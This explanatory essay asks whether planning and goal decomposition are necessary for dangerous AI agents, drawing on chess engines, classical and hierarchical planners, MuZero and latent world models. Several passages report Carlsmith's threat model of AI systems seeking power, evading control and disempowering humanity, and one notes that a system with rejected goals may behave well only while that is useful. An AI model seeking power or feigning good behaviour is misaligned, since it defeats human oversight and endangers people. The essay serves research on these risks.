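# Whether planning and goal decomposition are necessary for dangerous long-horizon AI agents

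## What does it mean for an AI agent to plan?

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about an environment and acts on it, usually over many steps. The environment can be a game board, a road or a company's computer network. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes such systems as ones that "can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision", without specifying how. Other writers focus on planning. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, tied the incentive to deceive people and escape their control to "long-term planning agents", and proposed that regulators bar developers from building sufficiently capable ones. Many accounts of AI catastrophe also assume that the dangerous system sets out a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out over a long time. Researchers disagree about whether an AI needs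 that ability to be generally competent or to do great damage, partly because they use "planning" to mean different things.

### One chess position, four programs

A chess position can introduce most of the vocabulary of planning. White, whose turn it is, has a queen on c4 and a knight on h6. Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind its own pawns on g7 and h7, and Black's only other piece is a rook on d8. White wins by moving the queen to g8, next to the king. The knight guards that square, so the king cannot take the queen and Black has to take it with the rook. The rook now blocks the king's only way out, and White moves the knight to f7, which is checkmate.

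A program's *policy* is the mapping from what it has observed to what it does next, here from positions to moves. Its *goal* is the outcome its choices serve, here checkmate. A *world model* is a representation from which it can predict the effects of its actions. The rules of chess do most of this work, since they fix which position follows each move, though they leave open which reply the opponent will choose. The *horizon* of a task is the number of steps in it that depend on one another: two White moves in this case, perhaps thousands in running a business. (AI researchers also speak of a system's "time horizon", meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate.)

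*Planning* means choosing actions at least partly on the basis of the predicted consequences of the alternatives. *Goal decomposition* means breaking a goal into subgoals, and those into actions that the agent can carry out. A chess player might notice that a knight check on f7 would end the game if something blocked g8, adopt "block g8" as a subgoal, and then find a queen move that achieves it. Planning and decomposition often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A program can plan by trying out sequences of moves without using subgoals, and a cook who follows a recipe from memory can work through subgoals without comparing the consequences of alternatives.

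Now suppose four programs all play queen to g8.

The simplest chess-playing agent looks up its move in a table that lists one move for each position. If a position differs from those in the table by even a single pawn, the agent has no move to look up. A bigger table doesn't help much. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) collected some 530 million board positions from 10 million online games. Only 14.7 per cent of the positions they drew from a fresh set of games had appeared in the first set, and most of those came from the opening moves. For a collection of chess puzzles, the figure was 1.33 per cent.

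The next program is a neural network that takes in the position and outputs a move after one fixed run of calculation, called a forward pass. This is *pattern recognition*, which means producing an output from learned regularities in one bounded computation, without comparing predicted futures. The queen sacrifice is an old and famous pattern, and many human players would find it the same way. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches ahead, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position in their dataset. They then trained networks to predict these estimates, of which there were about 15 billion. Their largest network solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. In fast games on the site Lichess, it earned a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.

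That network is slightly hard to classify. It scores each legal move in a separate pass, and the program picks the move with the highest score. Each score is, in a weak sense, a prediction about the move's consequences. But the procedure never generates a future position, so it still counts as pattern recognition, at least until someone shows that the network works out future positions internally. Ruoss and colleagues also trained one version that names a move directly, and another that uses the rules to generate the position after each legal move and scores that position. This last version already looks one move ahead. The difference between recognising and planning is a matter of degree here, so a definition that draws a sharp line between them would misdescribe real programs.

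The third program searches. It generates the positions that could follow each move, then the replies, then the answers to those replies, and picks the move that leads to the best results. If it looks only one move ahead, queen to g8 seems to lose the queen for nothing. If it looks two moves further, it finds checkmate and rates the move highly. Search makes even a well-trained network a good deal stronger. Ruoss and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, with and without search in the same tournament. It rated 2292 when its network chose moves without search, and 2858 when it ran 400 simulations before each move. Under the usual Elo formula for chess ratings, a gap that size means the stronger player takes about 96 per cent of the points.

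The fourth program searches in the same way and then learns from the search. After finding the queen move, it adjusts its network to rank that move higher next time. DeepMind trained AlphaZero this way, by having it play against itself. Once its developers stop the training and freeze the network, AlphaZero still searches but no longer learns.

### Loose and strict planning

The difference between the searching program and the one that also learns is central to an exchange between Joseph Carlsmith and Ben Garfinkel. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) argued that AI systems could one day take power from humanity. His argument concerns systems that plan, by which he means that they use models of the world to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, reviewed a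 draft and wanted more clarity about the role of planning in the argument. Carlsmith (2021) published the comments of Garfinkel and other reviewers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, where the two men continued the discussion underneath.

Garfinkel's example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016. When its tree search is on, AlphaGo simulates how different moves would play out and uses the simulations to decide. Without the search, he argued, it does not simulate moves, however well it plays. It picks the move its training has already led it to favor, and more time would not improve the choice. He allowed that, on a looser definition of planning, a network might do something equivalent to search within a single pass, but he thought this would take a huge number of layers, far more than eight.

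Carlsmith replied that he and Garfinkel seemed to mean different things by "planning". In the loose sense, which was Carlsmith's own, a system plans when it runs something like simulations and these at least partly determine its output. In the strict sense, which he took to be Garfinkel's, the simulations also leave the system with a different and better policy. He proposed a test in which the system receives an input, simulates and answers, and then receives the same input again. The test is whether the second answer can be better because of the simulating done in the first round.

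The searching program fails this test if it clears its memory between runs, because it has to rediscover the queen sacrifice each time it sees the position. The program that searches and learns passes. People mostly pass too, as Carlsmith noted, since someone who worked on a problem yesterday is usually better able to solve it today. A program with a frozen network could also pass by saving its search results in a file and reading the file next time, as long as the file counts as part of the system.

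Carlsmith's test may not capture Garfinkel's concern. Garfinkel's complaint about AlphaGo without search was that extra thinking time would not help it. Extra time does help AlphaGo with search, his example of a planner, but that program would fail Carlsmith's test if it kept nothing from one run to the next. A program can make better decisions with more computation without carrying the improvement into later runs. Carlsmith made a similar point later in his reply. He said a system is more worrying if people can increase its search depth, but that either sort of planner might allow this. Textbook usage does not settle whether a planner must retain its improvements. The computer scientist Marlos Machado, in slides for a university course, defines planning as any computation that takes a model as input and "produces or improves a policy". "Improves" fits the program that learns, while "produces"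 arguably covers a search that works out what to do in one position and then discards the result.

Carlsmith regards strict planning as the more worrying of the two because it lets a system change its policy without new data from outside, which makes unexpected behaviour more likely. If developers test a system in March and its own simulations have altered its policy by June, the March results describe a policy the system no longer uses. He treats this as part of a wider concern about systems that keep learning after release.

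Carlsmith's own argument requires only loose planning. It depends on a system noticing, while modelling the world, that more power would help it reach its objectives, and acting on that. He gave the example of a developer whose earlier loose planners never sought power. The developer then trains one that can run more sophisticated simulations. On some inputs, the new system finds through these simulations that seeking power would help it reach its objectives, so it seeks power. It doesn't need to remember the simulation afterwards. This seems right, and it means that freezing a model's weights, or wiping its memory after each task, would not by itself resolve Carlsmith's worry. He was somewhat reassured that strict planning may be less necessary for doing tasks well, though he expected developers to have other reasons to want systems that keep learning.

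### How a system works and how it behaves

Planning, on these definitions, is a mechanism that operates inside a system before it acts. Goal-directedness commonly describes behaviour: a system is goal-directed if what it does tends reliably towards some outcome. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) list having goals and planning separately among seven capacities that agents have in varying degrees. The others are representing the environment, expectation, decision-making, learning and autonomy. Because learning is also listed separately, strict planning in Carlsmith's sense combines two capacities that they treat as distinct.

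Their example of an agent near the bottom of the scale is the larva of a sponge. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a suitable spot on a coral reef to anchor itself. In chess, the table that stores queen to g8 is just as effective at delivering checkmate in that one position, and its internal workings are even simpler. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) makes the point with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without running a search, although the person who designed it did search for a solution.

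Planning can be just as hard to detect from behaviour. A chess program that searches thoroughly but has the wrong rule for how knights move can miss a checkmate and seem to have no goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this problem for tests that judge an agent by its actions, since a tester may mistake a lack of ability for a lack of purpose when an agent consistently fails. It also warns that a system with goals its makers would reject may behave well because doing so is useful to it at the time. Carlsmith does not assume that anyone can easily tell whether a system is planning, and he allows that a system which only answers questions might be. He counts AlphaGo and AlphaZero as planners and thermostats and forest fires as non-planners, but leaves open the case of AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft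 with complex, flexible strategies over long games.

A language model also doesn't count as planning in Carlsmith's sense just because it writes an excellent business plan on request, since it isn't using the plan to choose its own actions. Chess researchers use the word more freely. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a report on a later network from the Leela developers, labels an example position "long-term planning". The label describes a quality of the play and isn't evidence of how the network produced it.

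Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that researchers can measure goal-directedness and argue from there. Under one definition they examine, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it is optimising for that goal. A mouse that keeps heading for the cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. But if the maze contains a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, every route counts as optimal, and wandering looks the same as pursuit. Even in the ordinary maze, it is unclear whether the mouse wants this cheese, any cheese, or simply not to be hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measure shows how well a formal model fits a system and cannot be considered objective.

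Their argument is a good reason not to infer planning from purposeful-looking behaviour. It is a weaker objection to defining planning as a mechanism, although that definition has its own weakness. *Risks from Learned Optimization* counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches through possibilities using an objective explicitly represented inside it. Carlsmith drops the requirement of an explicit objective and requires only that the system do something close enough to planning to justify the same predictions. His standard is easier to apply to a neural network whose workings nobody fully understands, but it again relies on behaviour as part of the evidence.

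### Necessary for what?

The claim that planning is necessary can mean that no system could be competent across a wide range of tasks without it. Neural networks that play chess well without search are some evidence against this, but chess is a closed game with exact rules, and the networks learned from an engine that does search.

The claim that planning is necessary can also be about harm, meaning that an AI could not cause a particular kind of damage without planning. This claim has to be assessed separately for each kind of damage. A highly competent system that doesn't plan might still be unable to cause some harms, and a system that plans might cause others in ways that don't depend on its plans.

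Often, though, people who call planning necessary mean only that developers will build it, which is a forecast about money and engineering. Leela's developers could have a strong program without search, but they use search because it makes the program far stronger. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues observe in *Science* that companies are shifting towards general-purpose systems that act and pursue goals autonomously. Carlsmith lists reasons developers might not build systems that plan: translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require planning, specialised systems may have less use for it, and the risks themselves might deter developers. He still put the probability at 80 per cent that, if capable systems that plan with an understanding of power become feasible, there will be strong incentives to build them. The named reviewers who gave a figure for the same premise ranged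 from 20 to 90 per cent.

These claims are easy to confuse. Showing that a machine can be brilliant without planning does not show that companies will leave planning out, and evidence that every major company is building planners does little to establish whether a ban on planning would remove the danger.

"Dangerous" also covers a wide range of harms. Bengio and colleagues name large-scale social harms, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Serious accidents belong on the list as well, since an agent in charge of industrial equipment can kill people by misreading a sensor. Carlsmith's report concerns the most extreme harms. In his argument, AI systems seek power in unintended ways, do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage, and end up permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity. He separates this from the damage of a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown,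 which he calls passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it does not work against the people trying to contain it.

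## How do planning methods turn a goal into actions?

The searching chess program can predict where a move leads because its programmers gave it the rules of chess. Classical planning, the oldest branch of the field, extends this approach to any problem that a person can describe precisely enough. In *Structure and Inference in Classical Planning*, Lipovetzky defines the task as finding a sequence of actions that turns an initial state into one that meets the goal. He treats this as finding a path through a graph whose points are states and whose links are actions. The graph is usually far too big to write out, so the planner builds the parts it needs as it goes.

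### States, actions and a goal test

The best-known format for planning problems is STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. A state in STRIPS is a list of the facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts that the action adds to the list or deletes from it. A goal test checks whether certain facts are on the list.

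Suppose Ana lives in Leeds and has to give a talk in Lisbon. The action "fly from Manchester to Lisbon" has two preconditions: Ana is in Manchester, and she holds a ticket. The action adds the fact that she is in Lisbon and deletes the fact that she is in Manchester. Without the deletion, the planner's state would place her in both cities at once.

A planner can work forwards, applying every action whose preconditions hold until it reaches a state that satisfies the goal. It can also work backwards, finding an action that would achieve the goal and adopting that action's preconditions as new goals. If the goal is to be in Lisbon, a planner working backwards finds a flight from Manchester, which requires holding a ticket and being in Manchester. These become subgoals, and it finds a train across the Pennines to meet the second. Even a very simple planner can therefore generate subgoals that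 nobody listed for it.

The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With 10 choices at each of 12 steps, there are 10^12 sequences, and a computer that checks a million per second needs more than eleven days to get through them. A thirteenth step would make that nearly four months. In *Planning as Search* (1987), Richard Korf worked out how much subgoals can reduce this search. Three correct, independent subgoals divide the twelve steps into four parts of three steps, each with 10^3 sequences. Because the planner solves the parts separately, the counts add instead of multiplying. The total is 4,000 sequences, which the same computer checks in 0.004 seconds. In general, when subgoals divide a search over *d* steps with *b* choices at each into *k* equal parts, the number of sequences falls from b^d to k × b^(d/k).

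Correct subgoals can be hard to find, since they have to lie on some path to the goal. But a planner can tolerate some uncertainty about which subgoals are correct. If it has 50 candidates for each of the three waypoints and doesn't know which are right, it can search three steps ahead from the start and from each of the 150 candidates, then join the pieces that connect. That takes 151,000 sequences, still over six million times fewer than 10^12. If none of the candidates for a waypoint is right, however, searching between them won't produce a plan.

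Subgoals are independent if work on one does not affect the others. Many real subgoals are not independent but can still be achieved in a suitable order, a property Korf called serialisability. Suppose Ana needs a new passport and a visa, which the consulate sticks into the passport. She should get the passport first, because renewing it after getting the visa would cancel the visa. Some problems have no such order, or none that anyone has found. Korf (1985) gave the example of the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube. Its goal breaks down naturally into putting each piece in its place, but every algorithm known at the time had to disturb pieces it had already placed. A planner that cannot undo a finished subgoal gets stuck on such a puzzle. One that can undo finished subgoals can no longer search for each part separately, so decomposition reduces the search less, or not at all. Korf's remedy was to have the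 program search for macro-operators, stored sequences of moves that put one more piece in place and restore the earlier ones by the end.

### Breaking down a trip

Planners can also get their subgoals from people. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) report in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* that most practical planning systems of the previous fifteen years did this, using hierarchical task networks (HTNs). A task network is a collection of tasks with constraints on their order and on what must be true before or after each one. The agent can carry out primitive tasks, such as boarding a plane, directly. For each compound task, such as travelling to Lisbon, a person writes one or more *methods*, each of which gives a network of smaller tasks that would accomplish it.

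The planner picks a compound task and a method for it, then replaces the task with the method's smaller tasks and adds the method's constraints to the plan. It repeats this until only primitive tasks remain, then looks for an order that satisfies all the constraints. If it reaches a dead end, it backtracks to an earlier choice and tries another option.

Ana's network has three tasks in a fixed order: travel to Lisbon, give the talk, travel home. The talk is at ten on Tuesday morning and she can spend £350. The outward journey has two methods. She can fly early on Tuesday for £120, or fly on Monday evening for £90 and pay £70 for a hotel. Both methods include the compound task of reaching the airport, which she can do by train for £20 or by taxi for £110. The only method for getting home costs £150.

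The planner picks the Tuesday flight and then tries the train to the airport, but the first train arrives after the plane has left. It backtracks and tries the taxi. The plan now costs £230 and meets every constraint. Then the planner expands the journey home, which brings the total to £380 and puts the plan over budget. It has no other way to get Ana to the airport or home, so it goes back to the choice of flight. Monday's flight, the hotel, the train and the journey home cost £330, and the plan succeeds. The taxi became unaffordable only when the planner added the journey home. Erol and colleagues identify such interactions between compound tasks as the most difficult part of HTN planning.

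They also point out that an HTN planner accepts only plans that its methods can produce, whereas a STRIPS-style planner accepts any sequence of actions that makes the goal true. For example, a STRIPS-style planner could accept a plan in which someone without a driving licence gets to New York by learning to drive, passing the test and setting off. If the user doesn't want such plans, she can restrict the HTN planner's driving method to people who already have a licence. Compound tasks can also express things that a goal test cannot. Buying a house achieves the goal of having one but doesn't count as building one, and a round trip ends in the state it started from, so a planner that checked only the final state could satisfy it by staying at home.

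These restrictions help somewhat with safety because a person can inspect the methods before the planner runs. They also prevent the planner from discovering approaches that its methods don't cover. Worries about AI systems finding unexpected means to their goals apply much more naturally to open-ended search than to an HTN planner, even though the HTN planner uses goal decomposition most explicitly.

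### How hard planning is in theory

In the early 1990s, Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for the basic form of STRIPS, in which the facts contain no variables. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of any of them. Part of the difficulty is the number of possible states. Thirty facts that can each be true or false allow over a billion states, and in the worst case the shortest plan passes through nearly all of them. The search is still finite, because if any plan exists, there is one that never visits the same state twice. The planner can stop once it has ruled out all such plans.

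HTN planning lacks even this guarantee. Completing a compound task may require going through the same state many times, so the planner can't discard a plan just because it revisits a state. Erol and colleagues proved that general HTN planning is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine for every HTN problem whether a plan exists.

Erol and colleagues' proof uses context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings by replacing symbols with other symbols. Compound tasks represent the symbols still to be replaced, methods represent the rules, and primitive tasks represent the letters of the finished string. The proof puts two grammars in one planning problem and uses a fact called "turn" to make them produce letters alternately. Whenever the first grammar produces a letter, it adds a fact that only the same letter from the second grammar can remove. A plan then exists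 exactly when the two grammars can produce the same string. It was already known that no program can decide this for every pair of grammars, so no program can decide for every planning problem whether a plan exists. This result holds even when the facts contain no variables and no network has more than two tasks.

Fairly natural restrictions make the problem decidable again. One forbids methods that lead back to the task they started from, which suits manufacturing, where workers make components and then assemble them. Another puts the tasks in every network in a fixed order, so the steps of different tasks cannot interleave. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* shows that letting the planner add actions from outside its methods also restores decidability. If each network contains at most one compound task, and that task comes last, HTN planning without variables is exactly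 as hard as basic STRIPS.

All of these results concern the worst case, and many problems that people care about are much easier. Lipovetzky and Geffner, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, show that in many standard test domains a planner using a simple search can provably reach any single-fact goal in low polynomial time. For goals with several facts, their program uses the same search to order the facts and then achieve them one by one. Most modern classical planners decide where to search next using a heuristic, a rule that estimates how far each state is from the goal.

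Bylander's result also applies to systems that don't plan, because it is about the problem, whatever method a program uses to solve it. A neural network that recognises good plans in one quick pass faces the same worst cases as a search, and will presumably get some of them wrong.

### Learning routines that last many steps

STRIPS and HTN planners depend on people to describe the world. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by acting and receiving rewards. Many such programs estimate the value of each action in each state, which is the total reward expected from taking that action and acting well afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less because the program multiplies them by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay. Learning is slow when the reward comes only after hundreds of steps, and hierarchical reinforcement learning is meant to speed it up by treating a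 whole routine as a single choice.

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton organised learning programs into a hierarchy of managers and sub-managers. In their maze, a high-level manager dealt with large regions and could order the sub-manager below to move into a neighbouring region. The sub-manager divided its region into smaller ones and gave orders in turn. Each sub-manager had to learn what its orders meant, and its manager rewarded it for carrying them out even when they were bad for the system as a whole. It never saw the goals of the levels above its own manager. By design, most parts of the hierarchy therefore pursued something other than the system's overall goal, but the hierarchy explored the maze more efficiently than an ordinary learner without levels.

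Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh (1999) generalized the idea in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*. They defined an *option* as a routine with three parts: a set of states in which it can start, an inner policy that selects actions while it runs, and a stopping rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For a robot in a room, "leave by the north door" could be an option. It can start anywhere in the room, its inner policy selects the direction of each step, and it stops at the door.

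Suppose the robot starts option *o* in state *s*, and the option lasts *k* steps and ends in state *s′*. The robot then updates its estimate of the option's value, Q(s, o), as follows:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right]$$

The rewards collected on the way are r₁ to r_k, and α sets how far the estimate moves in each update. The term with the maximum is the value of the best option available at the end, discounted for all *k* steps. Suppose reaching the door takes four steps, each step gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.9, and the best option at the door is worth 20. After discounting, the four rewards add up to −3.44 and the 20 becomes 13.12, so this attempt gives an estimated value of 9.68. If the old estimate was 5 and α is 0.5, the new estimate is 7.34, so a single update has used the value at the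 door to revise an estimate from four steps earlier.

A robot that has learned these values doesn't need to plan. It can pick the option with the highest value and follow that option's policy without predicting the outcome. The robot can also use the same options to plan if it has a model of where each one ends and how much reward it gains or loses along the way. Sutton and his co-authors showed that, in a building with four rooms, planning could then proceed room by room instead of one square at a time.

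### MuZero and the learned rules

AlphaZero plans with tree search and learns from the results. It needs a simulator that applies the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise when the game is over. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulator with a model that their program, MuZero, learns.

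MuZero's model has three parts. A representation function turns recent observations, such as a Go board or video game frames, into a hidden state, an array of numbers. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function takes a hidden state and produces a policy (a probability for each action) and a value, which estimates how well things will go from there. MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, values and good moves, so the hidden state doesn't have to resemble the board or include anything those predictions don't need.

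To choose a move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible futures a little at a time. Each round, or simulation, has three stages. In the selection stage, the program starts at the current position and moves down the tree, choosing at each point the action with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c \cdot P(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\text{visits to all actions}}}{1 + \text{visits to } a}$$

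Here Q is the average value found so far after that action, P is the probability the network gave it, and c is about 1.25 in a search of ordinary size. Suppose that 100 simulations have passed through a position. Action A has an average value of 0.6, a probability of 0.5 and 80 visits, which gives it a score of about 0.68. Action B has an average value of 0.5, a probability of 0.1 and 4 visits, which gives it a score of about 0.75. The program tries B next because B's low visit count raises its score above A's.

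The expansion stage begins when the program reaches the edge of the tree. The program applies the dynamics function once to add a new hidden state and the prediction function once to evaluate it. In the backup stage, it combines that value with any rewards along the path and uses the result to update the average value and visit count of every action on the path. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. It then chose its move based on how often the search had visited each one.

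During training, MuZero plays games, stores them and is trained to predict them five steps ahead. Like AlphaZero, it adjusts its policy towards the search's choices. It also adjusts its predicted values towards the results that followed, and its predicted rewards towards the real ones.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also beat the best previous program that learned without a model in 42 of 57 Atari games. During play, MuZero kept improving at Go when it searched for up to a hundred times longer than in training. Its Atari performance levelled off at around 100 simulations, and it still played well with a single simulation, which amounts to using the network's policy with no look-ahead. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version on Ms. Pacman without search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Planning seems to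 have mattered more for learning Ms. Pacman than for playing Atari games after training, although the training comparison covers only that one game.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, examined what MuZero's hidden states contain. They trained versions for two board games and three Atari games, each with an extra network that turned hidden states back into pictures. The pictures became blurrier as the model predicted further ahead, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Pong. In the board game Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins, the search sometimes continued past the end of the game and let White complete a row after Black had already won. MuZero's estimate of who would win still stayed accurate for about ten steps beyond the end.

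The search works with such a flawed model partly because it averages the predicted values. In Go, some predicted values were too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancelled out. But in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the program played worse once it ran thousands of simulations per move, probably because errors had built up deep in the tree. Carlsmith worried more about planners whose search depth people can increase. That concern is strongest when the model is accurate, since a deeper search through a bad model can make a system less capable.

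### Planning on several time scales

Planning is harder for robots because they have no list of legal moves and perceive the world through images. Many recent systems plan with a learned world model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes models that predict future observations, such as video frames, from those that predict in a *latent space*, where a short list of numbers represents each observation. In the simplest latent planners, the user supplies a picture of the goal. The planner converts the current view and the goal picture into latent states, predicts where many action sequences would lead, and picks the sequence that ends closest to the goal. It carries out the first few actions, observes the result and replans.

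A planner that measures progress by closeness to a picture of the goal fails on some simple tasks. To move a cup, a robot arm has to move away from its final position to fetch the cup, but the planner counts that movement as lost progress. Longer tasks are harder because the number of possible action sequences grows, as Korf analysed, and the error in each predicted step carries into the next.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner, HWM, with two models that share a latent space. The short-range model predicts a fraction of a second ahead, and the long-range model predicts a few seconds ahead. The long-range model works with *macro-actions*, each of which compresses a series of movements into a few numbers. HWM first searches for macro-actions that would lead to the goal. It then takes the first predicted state along that route as a subgoal and uses the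 short-range model to search for movements that reach it. The training data were about 130 hours of robot recordings without rewards or task labels. On a real robot arm, HWM moved a cup to its target in 70 per cent of trials and a box in 60 per cent, while a planner with the same short-range model but no hierarchy never succeeded at either task.

The same experiments included robots that did not search. One used π0.5-DROID, a vision-language-action model, which is a network that maps camera images and a written instruction directly to movements. It succeeded with the cup in 68 per cent of trials, almost level with HWM, but with the box in only 36 per cent. The comparison is loose because π0.5-DROID received its goals in words instead of pictures and trained on roughly 77 times as much data as HWM. The results still suggest that hierarchical planning was a data-efficient way to do this job,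 but not the only way.

HWM uses a single latent space for both time scales, so its long-range predictions have to carry details that hardly matter at that range. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own latent space. Each level takes steps twice as long as those of the level below and learns to keep what it can predict that far ahead. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant has to cross a maze. The upper levels kept the ant's position and lost most of the detail about its legs, which swing too quickly to predict far ahead. The top level plans a coarse route to the goal, and the first state on that route becomes the subgoal for the level below. This process repeats at each level down to the movements of the joints.

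The planner without a hierarchy got the ant to its goal in 18 per cent of trials. Two levels raised this to 39 per cent and three levels to 73 per cent, with less computation spent on planning, but a fourth level lowered it to 63 per cent. To test how much of the gain came from measuring distance to the goal in a more abstract way, Zhang and colleagues gave the lowest-level planner of the three-level system that measure but no subgoals. It succeeded in at most 22 per cent of trials, so most of the improvement in this maze depended on the full hierarchy. Three levels did badly on Push-T, a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block into place. The recordings for that task were short and gave the upper levels too little to learn from.

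In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) found that adding a hierarchy can make a planner worse. They froze LeWorldModel, the compact single-level planner that H-JEPA also builds on, and added a higher level. On Push-T problems where the goal was 50 steps away, success fell from 52.7 to 38.7 per cent. When they replaced the planner's subgoals with real intermediate states from successful recordings, success rose to 73.3 per cent. Evidently, the lower level could follow good subgoals, but the upper level was producing bad ones.

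The upper level chose these subgoals because its own model predicted that they would lead to the goal. With macro-actions taken from real recordings, the model's error was 0.081 at the first subgoal and 0.216 at the second. With macro-actions that the search selected, the error at the predicted endpoint was only 0.011, but the error at the first subgoal was 0.347. The search had found combinations of numbers that no real movement had produced and for which the model happened to predict success. Caselli and colleagues then kept the search close to macro-actions from the training data. This raised success to 48.7 per cent, and to 64 per cent when the planner also kept to its original list of subgoals instead of replanning. At 75 steps, however, keeping to the original list did worse than replanning. Korf's figure of 4,000 sequences rests on the assumption that the subgoals are correct, which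 has to be shown for a system that invents its own.

### What people supply and what the system learns

These methods differ greatly in how much of the work people do in advance.

| Method | What people supply | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS-style search | The starting state, the goal test, and every action with its preconditions and effects | Nothing |
| HTN planning | The starting state, the actions, the initial tasks and the methods for breaking them down | Nothing |
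| Feudal learning | The levels of the hierarchy, a reward and an environment to practise in | Which orders to give and how to carry them out |
| Options | A reward, an environment and, in the basic version, the options themselves | The value of each option |
| AlphaZero | The rules of the game, including what counts as winning | A policy and a value for each position |
| MuZero | Rewards, an environment and the legal moves in the current position | A model of the game, a policy and values |
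| HWM and H-JEPA | Recordings of actions and their results, the time scales and a picture of the goal | World models and macro-actions, which the planner uses to find subgoals |

In every row, the final goal comes from people, whether as a goal test, a list of tasks, a reward or a picture. The newer systems handle more of the steps between the goal and the actions, and their subgoals are harder for people to check. People can read an HTN planner's methods before it runs, but a subgoal in H-JEPA is a list of numbers, and Zhang and colleagues had to train separate networks to turn such lists into pictures. Language models can write their forecasts in words, but those words may not be reliable. *Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a model fine-tuned to write forecasts before acting learned to produce plausible ones, but it didn't become good at prediction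 until the researchers added an earlier stage of training on what actually happened next.

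## Can pattern recognition alone yield general intelligence?

STRIPS planners, MuZero and H-JEPA all choose actions by predicting where those actions will lead. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that machines could be intelligent without such predictions. His robot Allen had three layers of control that connected its sensors fairly directly to its motors. One layer kept it from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third made it pick out distant places and head for them. Allen had no map and no central planner. Brooks held that the world is its own best model, since a robot that can look at the room again has little need for a stored copy. He proposed to build up to higher intelligence by adding layers one at a time.

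The scaling view is a later and much better funded relative of this idea. Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a language model's error in predicting the next piece of text falls smoothly as its developers add parameters, data and computing power. Some researchers took this to mean that a large enough predictor would become generally intelligent without anyone building a planner into it. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is a favourite of theirs, but it doesn't go that far, since it names search as one of two methods that keep improving with more computing power. Developers have also moved away from the pure form of this view. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, credits reinforcement learning and alignment work alongside pre-training.

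Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong starting point. He left Meta after twelve years and raised a reported $1 billion to build world models instead (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions, though he made an exception for coding and mathematics, where manipulating symbols is most of the reasoning. At Brown University (2026), he explained that a system with a world model can use it to plan. He still held this view in October 2026, when 凤凰网 reported his remarks in Seoul that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, while a teenager learns to drive in a few hours (*“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

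Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, and his colleagues made a narrower criticism in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They argued that a language model can suggest plausible plans but cannot reliably tell whether those plans work, and proposed pairing it with a separate program that checks each plan and sends the errors back to the model. In 2025, after models trained to reason in writing had become common, his group warned against treating their written reasoning as a record of thinking.

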